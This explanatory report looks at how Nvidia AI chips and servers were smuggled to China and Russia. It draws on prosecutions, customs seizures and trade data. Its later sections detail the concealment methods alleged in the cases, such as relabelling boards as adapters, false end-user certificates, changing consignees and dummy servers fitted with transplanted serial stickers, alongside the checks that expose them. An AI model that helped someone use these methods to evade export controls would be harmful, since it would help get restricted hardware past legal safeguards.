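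The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four export attempts. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. American investigators stopped the third and fourth, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s. The goods went, or were due to go, through Malaysia and Thailand. The public announcement leaves out who received them there.

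More than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China funded the purchases. That is about $9,700 a chip if it all went toward the 400 A100s, but some may have been for the later orders. Janford was a far smaller operation than Earthmade. It began in September 2023, almost a year after the A100 came under export controls, so the defendants could not plausibly have thought the rules were a recent change.

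Ho faces four counts of violating export controls, Raymond two, and Li and Chen one each, based on their alleged roles. They also face conspiracy, smuggling and money-laundering charges. Each export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Why Singapore has charged fraud

The Singaporean case involves some of the same kinds of goods and intermediaries, but nobody in it is charged with illegal export. The main defendants are Aperia International and two related companies, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Police have also charged the group's chief executive, Alan Wei, its chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, and its head of sales, Aaron Woon.

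Between November 2023 and February 2025, these three people allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Preliminary investigations traced servers from Dell and Super Micro as far as Malaysia, but the authorities have not publicly established where the servers went next.

Separate charges concern Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023 Li allegedly told Super Micro twice that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it wanted to buy and lease them to others. Police say Li also falsely claimed to be an employee of Luxuriate Your Life.

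The newest charges, which police brought on 13 November 2026, are against Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne reported that the two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions (about 22 servers each) and that Shi faces one charge per transaction.

If all 917 were AI servers at $300,000 each, they would be worth about $275 million. They could be among the $390 million of servers in the first charges of February 2025, so adding the two figures might count the same machines twice.

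At least 917 servers are known to have gone from the manufacturers to Aperia, then to Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Some servers went to Malaysia, but it is not clear which company sent them or whether they included any of these 917.

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged suspects with fraud because the country's export law probably does not cover these chips. The law controls "strategic goods" on a list that follows international agreements among supplier countries, and those agreements contain no equivalent to the unilateral American limits on AI chips. Singapore has said it will act against companies that use deception to evade controls they are subject to, but it does so under its own law. Sending an H100 server to Malaysia, or even to China, may therefore be a serious crime under American law but not an export offence in Singapore.

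The suppliers asked who would use the servers because American law made them responsible for checking. A false answer can still support a charge of fraud by false representation in Singapore, where lying to a supplier is an offence whatever the goods are.

This also makes the case easier to prove. An export prosecution would need evidence of what was in the servers and where they ended up, whereas the fraud charge depends on whether an Aperia company was going to be the end user. If Aperia sold 917 servers to two other companies in Singapore, its statement about those servers may have been false before any of them left the country.

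Shi is charged with a form of money laundering, with the servers themselves treated as the proceeds of crime. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

A conviction might reveal little about smuggling, because prosecutors could win every charge without proving that any server reached China. An acquittal would not show that the servers stayed in Malaysia, either.

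Aperia was probably not Company-1, although Super Micro was a supplier in this case and the manufacturer in the American one. Singapore charged Aperia's chief executive and head of sales in February 2025, and Company-1 was allegedly taking delivery of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers two months later.

### Malaysia's airport seizures

Malaysia can act on the movement of the chips under its July 2025 permit rule. The rule covers transit as well as exports and applies in free zones, so servers that are only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur can need a permit.

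Customs officers used the rule twice at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026. On 5 June they found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone. The paperwork listed the servers as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit stop, The Straits Times reported. On 15 October officers found another 30 servers declared as electronic components, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

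Both consignments were bound for another Asian country. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, the October servers had also come from an Asian country, under a single air waybill, and officials have refused to name the origin or the destination. No official has confirmed that the destination was China, though it is the obvious guess. A Malaysian company that helped arrange the October shipment was assisting the investigation, and customs had made no arrests by 28 October.

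Customs valued the 72 servers at 52.9 million ringgit in total, about $180,000 each, and the 30 servers at 49.5 million ringgit, about $400,000 each. The 30 servers could be worth more because they have newer chips or more chips per server, but officials have not identified the chips.

Officials suspect that one network was behind both shipments and three others. They put the total for the five cases at more than 100 million ringgit, which Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* gives as about $25 million. The June and October seizures alone come to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other three must have been small unless the official total is very rough.

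The airport's customs director said that goods going from one Asian country to another were sent through Malaysia, even though it requires a permit, to avoid restrictions at the next destination. The stop gives the goods a new point of departure, so customs officers there might see cargo from Kuala Lumpur instead of, say, Taipei.

An exporter or forwarder that has controlled chips, or is unsure about its hardware, must submit an assessment form at least 30 days before the goods move. It must list the chip model, onward destination, end user and intended use. The government then decides whether a permit is necessary. None of the ordinary shipping papers contains all of this information. A Malaysian prosecutor could have a case just because a required permit was missing, wherever the servers were going.

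Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). This is a company's statement about one machine and not part of a prosecution, but it connects a delivery in Malaysia to a location in China, which customs totals can't do.

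### Taiwan and Thailand

A case in Taiwan gives the clearest breakdown of routes. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, brought charges concerning 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that the United States bans from sale to China. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, including a manager at Nvidia and two people from Super Micro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

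| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Taiwan – Indonesia – China | 50 |
| Taiwan – China directly | 16 |
| Taiwan – Japan – Hong Kong – mainland China | 8 |
| Never left Taiwan | 56 |

More than two-thirds of the 74 servers that reached China went through Indonesia. The Indosat deal had suggested that Chinese companies rent computing power in Indonesia, and the Taiwanese case suggests that the country is also a transit point.

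The Japanese route used a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan. According to the prosecutors' document, staff had to visit any client that bought more than eight high-end AI servers. The Japanese route carried exactly eight, the largest order that would have avoided a visit, though this could be a coincidence.

Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager, whom they identified only by the surname Chang, authorised the release of the chips. Chang is a different person from the Super Micro manager in the American case. Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison for Chang and three others. They also allege that some defendants created fake websites and gave false information to get around the export restrictions.

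Two months before the charges in Taiwan, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* that re-exporting chips to China was not a crime under Taiwanese law. AP, however, describes the charges as illegal export. If Zafar is right, the case may depend heavily on the false information, as it does in Singapore.

Thailand appears in other countries' cases but seems to have brought none of its own. Some of Janford's chips allegedly passed through Thailand, and BIS put companies there on the Entity List in November 2026. The lack of a Thai prosecution is weak evidence about how many chips went through the country, because without a local permit rule or a deceived supplier, Thai prosecutors might have had few grounds for charges.

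### Where the true destination leaves the paperwork

On most of these routes, a company in Southeast Asia took delivery under its own name. The seller's paperwork covered only that delivery, and a second set of papers covered the onward shipment.

| Case | What the seller or exporter stated | Who took delivery outside the United States | Who paid the seller or exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Company-1 was the end user | Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan, then Company-1 | Company-1 |
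| ALX | The goods were for Singapore or Malaysia | Freight forwarders and shipping companies | Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Janford | A false destination | Unnamed recipients in Malaysia and Thailand | Senders in China |
| Earthmade | Permitted users and destinations | Unnamed recipients in Malaysia and Singapore | Two Malaysian shipping companies, for at least $176 million |
| Aperia | An Aperia company was the end user, according to what it told suppliers | Aperia, then other companies in Singapore | Aperia |

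China was left out of the paperwork earlier in some cases than in others. Company-1 and Aperia allegedly misled the manufacturers when they placed their orders. A manufacturer that believed them could then have unknowingly repeated the false information on every later form. In the ALX, Janford and Earthmade cases, the exporters themselves allegedly knew about the Chinese buyers. The false destination entered the record when they prepared to ship the goods out of the United States.

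The second set of papers, for export from Malaysia, may have named China as the destination. Before Malaysia's permit rule, a forwarder in Kuala Lumpur had less reason to hide where servers were going. An accurate Malaysian export declaration would have contradicted the American filing for the same goods, but neither government routinely saw the other's records. In the Earthmade case, someone allegedly told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to China.

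Payment records sometimes revealed the Chinese customer when the shipping papers did not. ALX's export filings showed goods going to Singapore and Malaysia, while its bank statements showed money coming from Hong Kong and China. Comparing the two kinds of records would have helped less with Earthmade, whose payments came from Malaysia, and not at all with Company-1, which both received the servers and paid for them.

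Smugglers find a Southeast Asian intermediary convenient, but they don't need one. Taiwanese prosecutors say 16 of the B300 servers went straight to China. When smugglers do use an intermediary, the most useful check is to compare what arrives at its warehouse with what leaves. Malaysia's permit rule should make that easier, since it requires a forwarder to name the next destination and the end user. Smugglers seem to have responded by describing servers as components, for which nobody would expect a permit, as they did in the papers for the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

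## How strong is the evidence for routes through the Gulf and to Russia?

Lawyers and officials have said that smugglers could reroute controlled technology through the Gulf, but no published prosecution appears to describe an AI chip that reached China through the region. The evidence for a route to Russia is much stronger. Trade records from 2024 list more than a thousand AI servers that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai exported to Russia.

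### Suspicions about the Gulf

*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants, and the transit points it names are in Southeast Asia. Taiwan's B300 case involved Indonesia and Japan. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how three people allegedly used fake Thai customers in a failed attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million.

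The evidence for a Gulf route is only suspicion, mostly about other goods. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at the firm K&L Gates, told Gerut that smugglers typically export controlled technology from the United States to a country such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or the Maldives, and then to Russia or China. He gave no example involving AI chips. Bloomberg has reported that the vast majority of restricted goods enter Russia as re-exports from countries such as China, Turkey and the UAE, according to an article that The Edge Malaysia (2024) republished. The article names no AI chip that passed through the Gulf.

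In its July 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS said that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the country's transport links.

In November 2026 BIS named five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", none of them in the Gulf. This does not mean that BIS considers the Gulf safe. It needed a new rule for the five countries because most buyers there could import AI chips without a licence, whereas buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed one since November 2023.

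The licence requirement may partly explain why there are no Gulf cases. A front company in Kuala Lumpur could order servers without government review, while a supplier selling to one in Dubai would have had to tell BIS who was buying and why. But the lack of charges is weak evidence about recent years. Rybicki expects cases now under investigation to take several years to reach court.

### Licensed sales to Gulf data centres

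The Gulf lawfully receives large numbers of AI chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 19 November 2025) reported that the United States had approved sales to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

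If a rack holds 72 of those 70,000 chips, they would fill about 970 racks. Indosat paid about $3 million for each of its slightly older Blackwell racks, and at that price the Gulf purchases would cost about $3 billion. This is almost as much as the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysia's and China's figures for server trade. A sudden rise of a few billion dollars in exports to the Gulf could therefore be entirely lawful.

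The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance, but its announcement did not spell out the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising them, which suggests that outsiders still could not see them in January 2026. If the two companies must report the location of every chip, rather than only a total, an inspector can check those locations against the racks in a building.

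Since 10 July 2026, some recipients in the UAE have not needed a licence. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, press reports exaggerated this change, since BIS must still approve recipients by name. The table follows Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Does the exporter need a licence for AI chips? |
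|---|---|
| UAE government | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, but the approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI | No |
| MGX, an Emirati company | Yes, though BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes, unless they apply for approved status and receive it |
| Any company with a Chinese parent | Yes |

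The exemption applies only if the final consignee and every end user in the UAE are on the approved list. If G42 bought servers for an unlisted company in Dubai, the exporter would still need a licence.

Approved recipients must also obey the rules on how they use the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies worldwide, so it covers data centres in Abu Dhabi as well as Johor. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

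BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion as the two main reasons for treating the country more favorably. The announcement includes no inspection results or other evidence of how well the UAE has kept that commitment.

Dropping the licence requirement also removes a record, because an exporter that applies for a licence tells BIS in advance who will receive the chips and how many. Without an application, BIS has to rely on what the recipients report and on American export filings, which do not cover racks flown straight from Taiwan.

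### What Gulf trade figures show and hide

Much of Dubai's trade is in foreign goods that merchants import and resell abroad. A large part of this trade passes through free zones such as Jebel Ali, next to the emirate's main port. Dubai publishes separate figures for direct trade, free-zone trade and trade through customs warehouses, so an analyst who uses only the direct figures will miss many goods.

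Suppose a distributor flies 100 Taiwanese servers, worth $30 million, into a free zone in Dubai. It sells 40 to a data centre in Dubai and sends the other 60 by truck to Riyadh. Taiwan records $30 million of exports to the UAE. Dubai's direct trade figures include only the 40 servers that left the zone for the local market, worth $12 million. The other $18 million of servers are in the free-zone figures, so they seem to be missing if Taiwan's exports are compared with direct trade alone.

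The second leg, from Dubai to Saudi Arabia, is harder to check. Dubai records an $18 million re-export to Saudi Arabia. If Saudi Arabia records imports by country of origin, it counts the 60 servers as imports from Taiwan, so the two sets of figures differ by $18 million even though every server arrived.

If the distributor told Dubai customs the 60 servers were going to Riyadh but sent them to China, the gap would be the same. The analyst would have to look for a difference in Saudi and Chinese imports of Taiwanese servers, where 60 machines would be too few to notice in the much larger totals.

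The UAE's detailed figures can also be late, reaching UN Comtrade more than a year after the trade. A full comparison for 2026, the first year after the G42 and Humain approvals, may therefore not be possible until 2028. Servers that only change planes at Dubai's airport may never appear in the published figures.

BIS could make a better comparison by checking recorded exports against its own licences. AI chips for the UAE needed a licence from November 2023 to July 2026, so BIS knows how many it approved. If Taiwan and the United States together exported far more AI servers to the UAE than BIS had licensed, the excess would need an explanation. The result would be approximate because the HS codes are broad, and the check would miss licensed chips that a buyer later sent elsewhere. BIS could not do the same for Malaysia because it had no such count.

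### The Mumbai drug company

Bloomberg analysed trade data from ImportGenius and another vendor, NBD, and found that Shreya Life Sciences had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia for $300 million between April and August 2024. Shreya makes insulin, antibiotics and other generic medicines. Sujit Kumar Singh founded it in Moscow in 1995, and it still sells drugs in Russia.

The servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, a model that holds eight AI chips. Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of them, all of which listed H100s. Together these would have contained almost 8,000 chips. The rest could have contained chips from Nvidia or its competitor AMD, because Dell sells the model with either.

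| Leg | What the records list | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia to India | 1,407 servers of this model from March to August 2024; Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered them, and the supplier was the Singapore branch of another Dell company | How many stayed in India |
| Within India | Nothing, because the goods crossed no border | Who sold the servers to Shreya |
| India to Russia | 1,111 servers, which two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported | Who used them |

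The paperwork for at least 834 of the servers that went to Russia listed Malaysia as their origin. The records don't include serial numbers, so they can't prove that these were the machines Dell's subsidiary had imported. But the model, origin and dates match, and the imports were large enough to cover every server that Shreya exported. The match is far closer than the one researchers found for the A100s that passed through Malaysia to Chengdu.

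Main Chain's background suggests that it was a middleman. It registered in January 2023, and its director had previously run a travel agency and a tour operator, both of which had closed. The company describes itself as an importer and wholesaler of computer equipment, so the servers probably went on to other users in Russia.

Shreya began exporting computer hardware to Russia in September 2022 with a consignment worth about $755,000 for Lanprint. Shreya stopped dealing with Lanprint and another Russian customer, Silkway, two months before the United States sanctioned both in September 2023, then switched to Main Chain. Hayers Infotech, a second Indian company at Shreya's Mumbai address, also supplied Main Chain. The two Indian companies exported $434 million of high-tech goods to Russia after February 2022, and the Dell servers made up about 70% of that.

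In 2022–23, Shreya also owed 85% of its borrowings to Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank that finances the country's defence industry. The debt could help explain how a drug company came to trade in servers, but Bloomberg did not report that the bank had paid for them.

Dell told Bloomberg that it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and that it requires resellers to follow export controls. It said it acts against partners that break the rules and may end the relationship, but it did not explain in its published reply how Shreya got the servers. Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment, and reporters who visited its office twice found nobody available to speak. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* (2024) reports that Shreya also did not respond to an invitation from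 a human rights group.

The sales were legal in India, which had not joined the American and European sanctions on Russia. American export law covered the servers but is hard to enforce against an Indian company. In *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, Nover thought it was unclear what the United States could do unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen.

On 30 October 2024, two days after Bloomberg published its findings, the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Shreya and several other Indian companies, cutting Shreya off from dealings with Americans. India's foreign ministry said that, as it understood the matter, the companies had not broken Indian law.

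### Why the Russian route was visible

Shreya had little reason to deceive Indian customs about a lawful export, so the model and the Russian destination appeared in the records. Indian customs records are for sale, whereas an equally honest declaration in Singapore or Taiwan would probably have stayed confidential. C4ADS used the same kind of data to find much smaller shipments from India to China and Hong Kong.

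The search was also simpler because restrictions on Russia are broader than those on China. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan restrict exports to Russia of everything under 8471.50, the customs code for these servers. An analyst can therefore treat any large shipment under that code as suspicious without knowing which chips are inside. Ordinary servers can lawfully go to most buyers in China, so the same search for China would return a lot of legitimate trade. A drug company that exports $300 million of servers is also much more conspicuous than an electronics distributor doing the same.

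If anyone lied in the Russian case, they probably did so during the sale inside India, for example by telling Dell that the servers would stay there. Customs would have had no record of such a lie. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly needed to keep buying from a manufacturer that was auditing it, so it had to hide the onward shipments as well.

Comparing national trade totals would probably not have exposed the route. Malaysia and India could both have correctly recorded the leg from Malaysia to India. India recorded the leg to Russia, but Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so India's total had no official Russian counterpart. The study of exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan relied on goods that appeared in one country's published records but were missing from another's, whereas Shreya's servers went to the destinations declared in their paperwork.

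At eight chips each, the 1,111 servers on the Russian route would have contained about 8,900 chips, only 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. But they were worth 22 times as much as the 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong in which C4ADS found restricted chips. The sanctions on Shreya have since given other Indian exporters a reason to leave the model number out of their declarations.

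## How do smugglers disguise the goods and the paperwork?

Shreya Life Sciences could send servers to Russia under their real model number because Indian law allowed the export. Smugglers shipping restricted chips from the United States to China have to hide either the chips or their destination from American officials. The fullest published account of how they do this comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation that followed Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina to warehouses around New York.

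### Operation Gatekeeper

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. These took place between October 2024 and May 2025 and involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

Hao Global agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for about $160 million, an average of about $22,900 a chip. Investigators said about $50 million worth reached China and that they had stopped roughly $100 million more, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*.

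The Wire China reported that Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 boards and totaled $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

The next buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. In January 2025 Hsu ordered another 300 boards for $55.6 million, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped a consignment in Atlanta in February because its shipping information was wrong, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

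Hsu then switched to the New York warehouses, where workers covered the Nvidia labels with other labels. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, hired and directed these workers. On 13 May 2025, agents quietly removed chips and servers worth more than $30 million from a warehouse in New Jersey.

The people waiting for the goods thought someone had stolen them. One offered an undercover agent $1 million for their return, about 3% of their value, and asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to check the goods first. The team checked them on 27 May, and the money arrived in an account the American government controlled. When three trucks came the next day, BIS agents openly detained everything.

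Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries a maximum of 20. Both pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in early 2026. Hsu faces up to 10 years for smuggling and five for the export violations, but agreed to cooperate and could receive less, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

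A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026. By December 2026, no sentence for Hsu or verdict on Gong or Yuan appears to have been published. EconoTimes mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence among five American cases, including this one, but does not specify which cases they belong to.

### Labels on the goods

The workers' stickers carried the brand name "SANDKYAN". Agents could find no such company, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit in the case against Gong. The stickers described the boards as an "adapter module" or "adapter group" and gave invented model numbers. Some listed the origin as China and others as Taiwan. When an undercover agent asked one worker why they were changing the labels, the worker said it was for "export purposes".

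Relabelling makes it harder to detect false papers by the usual method of opening the box. A customs officer who reads "adapter" on both the invoice and the product has no obvious reason to look further. The stickers even hampered investigators who knew what they were looking for. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the affidavit in the case against Yuan, states that BIS could not determine the part number or model of 23 of the boards it detained.

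The seller's records would still identify the same goods as Nvidia products. In the New Jersey warehouse, agents found an invoice for 100 H200s that listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination. Discarded packaging contained two bills of lading from a Massachusetts retailer that sells Nvidia chips.

The smugglers also needed their own accurate list so their customers would know which "adapters" were which. Yuan's inspectors allegedly carried photographs of the relabelled boards and an inventory that included 91 H200 boards, the same number BIS counted.

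Fake labels can also attract suspicion. Yuan allegedly had 85 A100s stored at the Virginia office and told an employee not to put false labels on them because the labels could cause problems. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and handed them to investigators. Someone else had relabelled the chips by the time agents found them in New Jersey.

### Descriptions and product codes

From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". It marked them as needing no licence and left the export-control classification blank. O'Neill regards the blank field as a sign of concealment, but exporters may legitimately leave it blank for many everyday goods, so the omission was consistent with the false description.

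A false description also requires a false HS code, because a mismatch between the two may attract attention. A smuggler who declares an AI board as an adapter has to choose a code that fits adapters, so the board isn't counted in the trade figures for computers and their parts.

Some of Hsu's shipping papers described the chips as "computer servers", which is vague but close to the truth. The labels on Yuan's 85 A100s called them "contactor controllers", a kind of electrical switching equipment. That description is less likely to turn up in a search for computer hardware, but it is easier to recognize as false once someone opens the box. The label on the H100 shipped from Malaysia was harder to judge because it named both a gaming brand, "GeForce", and a restricted chip.

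The quantities can look odd too. A March 2025 bill of lading listed three pallets of "adapter groups", and the related papers listed 23 pieces, or about eight per pallet. A pallet of small computer adapters would normally hold many more.

Weight is difficult to falsify because airlines charge by it and need it to balance the aircraft. In Operation Gatekeeper, the orders to the warehouse operator typically omitted the contents and gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. An investigator could still have compared those weights with the weights on later paperwork that listed the goods as adapters.

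Dividing the declared value by the weight gives another check:

value per kilogram = declared value ÷ weight

An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and costs about $300,000, or $2,300 a kilogram. A two-kilogram laptop that costs $1,000 is worth $500 a kilogram. If the exporter declares the server's full value but calls it an ordinary computer, its price per kilogram should stand out. Declaring a value of $20,000 would lower that to about $150 a kilogram, but the buyer would still have to pay the real price, so the invoice and the bank records would differ by $280,000.

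### False end users

Hsu claimed that the first 60 boards would stay in the United States, so as far as Lenovo knew, the sale was domestic and there was no export to declare. The courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina. Hao Global supported such claims with false end-user certificates and gave vacant office suites in Texas as business addresses. Lenovo told The Wire China that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

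Hao Global's bank records contradicted its statements about the Thai user. Fortune Global, a logistics company, paid Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hao Global paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. Lenovo would have seen only the second payment. Even an investigator who saw both would need to rule out an innocent explanation, such as Fortune Global acting as the Thai company's purchasing agent.

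Smugglers need documents to support false end-user statements. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official accused the defendants in the Janford case of "creating fake contracts". In Yuan's case, people allegedly tried to assemble such documents after the event.

After BIS detained the New Jersey goods, members of the group discussed presenting Yuan's company as the customer. They drafted end-user wording that described the boards as spares for maintenance in the United States. A document in their chat then listed weaknesses in the story: a Colorado company in the supposed chain of sales was a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, some contracts, orders and invoices did not exist, and BIS might examine a Singapore company's international bank transfers.

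An affidavit alleges that Yuan said in messages that the dates on some papers would be wrong if his company became the customer, and that altering them would look obvious. Yuan has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are accurate, the group was worried about the same records that an investigator would want to compare.

Calling the supposed end user is an easy check, provided the caller finds the number independently. The Thai company that Hsu named might have said it had ordered nothing. But a call would not have exposed Company-1 in the Super Micro case, because its executives allegedly helped present it as the end user.

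Checks on buyers sometimes stop a sale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people in another case linked to Super Micro servers. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks several times and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia has an interest in presenting its checks as effective, and one success does not show how often false buyers get through.

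### Changing consignees

The export filings for the "adapters" gave an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. The exporter was supposedly a company in Colorado, but agents who visited its address found a shared office where nobody had heard of it. They also could not find a valid bank account or any business activity for the company. The contact named on the papers worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

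The March bill of lading for three pallets of "adapter groups", however, named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final consignee. Comparing the bills of lading with the export filings could therefore have exposed the route. Comparing national trade totals would not have helped, because the United States takes its published figures for exports to Canada from Canadian import records, so the two countries' figures automatically match.

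The 85 A100s from Yuan's office changed identity on paper within days. According to Fox, the papers changed suddenly after agents visited the warehouse.

| Date in 2025 | Record | Shipper or sender's address | Goods | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Bill of lading for collection in Virginia | Yuan's company | – | The goods went to a New Jersey warehouse |
| 3 June | Packing papers and labels | An address in Colorado | "Contactor controllers" | A company in Germany |
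| 6 June | Air-freight papers | A retailer in Massachusetts | "Contactors controller" and "PCIE modules" | A company in Taiwan |
| 10 June | BIS inspection | – | 85 A100s worth about $663,000 | Detained in the United States |

The German company also looked suspicious, because the Shenzhen company's employee had registered it through the German consulate in China. According to sales records, a Singapore company had bought the A100s from the Massachusetts retailer. The Singapore company also signed the end-user certificate for Taiwan. A legitimate shipment can change destination if a sale falls through, but that would not explain why the chips were later described as switching equipment.

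"PCIE modules" was a cleverer description than "contactors controller" because AI chips do use PCI Express, a standard link between computer components, and so do many products that need no licence. When BIS asked for documents, one member of the group said he had given the freight forwarder a "PCIE Module Catalogue", a kind of document that can make a description look credible without showing what is in the box.

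### Dummy servers

When inspectors wanted to see Company-1's servers in the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummies that looked like Super Micro machines. The real servers had already gone to China, according to the Department of Justice.

EconoTimes reported that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. At $300,000 each, 2,107 real servers would be worth about $632 million, a quarter of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 allegedly spent.

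In December 2025 the group prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions.

An inspector checks a server by looking up the serial number on its sticker in the manufacturer's sales records. If Super Micro sold a server with that number to Company-1, the number matches, even if the sticker has been moved to an empty copy and the original is in Shanghai. A match proves only that the sticker, or a good reproduction of it, is in the warehouse.

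Switching a machine on is a much better test. An inspector can then compare the serial number stored in its electronics with the sticker and ask the chips to perform a calculation. This need not take long, because a random sample can be small. If only 10% of 2,107 servers were dummies, testing 20 would find at least one about 88% of the time:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If every server were a dummy, testing one would be enough to reveal the deception. But a buyer who keeps the servers in a warehouse has a plausible excuse for not switching them on, because the warehouse may not have a suitable power supply or cooling.

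Records from outside the warehouse could also contradict the audit. The logistics company that repacked the real servers should have had delivery instructions and invoices. Electricity bills can show whether a data centre is running thousands of servers, but not whether a warehouse is storing them. Finding a server in China while its serial number sticker was still in Southeast Asia would be especially strong evidence, if investigators had read the serial number from the machine itself.

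Sun, who has pleaded guilty, must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, is due in court on 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes.

### Small parcels and hand-carried chips

Smugglers can avoid commercial paperwork by having a traveller carry the chips. One Chinese student received $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Semafor described. Each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars. If they were worth $25,000 each, the student's fee was 0.4% of their total value.

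Chips carried in a passenger's luggage travel without a commercial invoice or air waybill. If the passenger declares nothing, customs has no entry for them either, so they don't appear in the trade figures of the origin or destination country. The only records may be those of the original sale, the passenger's flight booking and the payment for carrying the chips.

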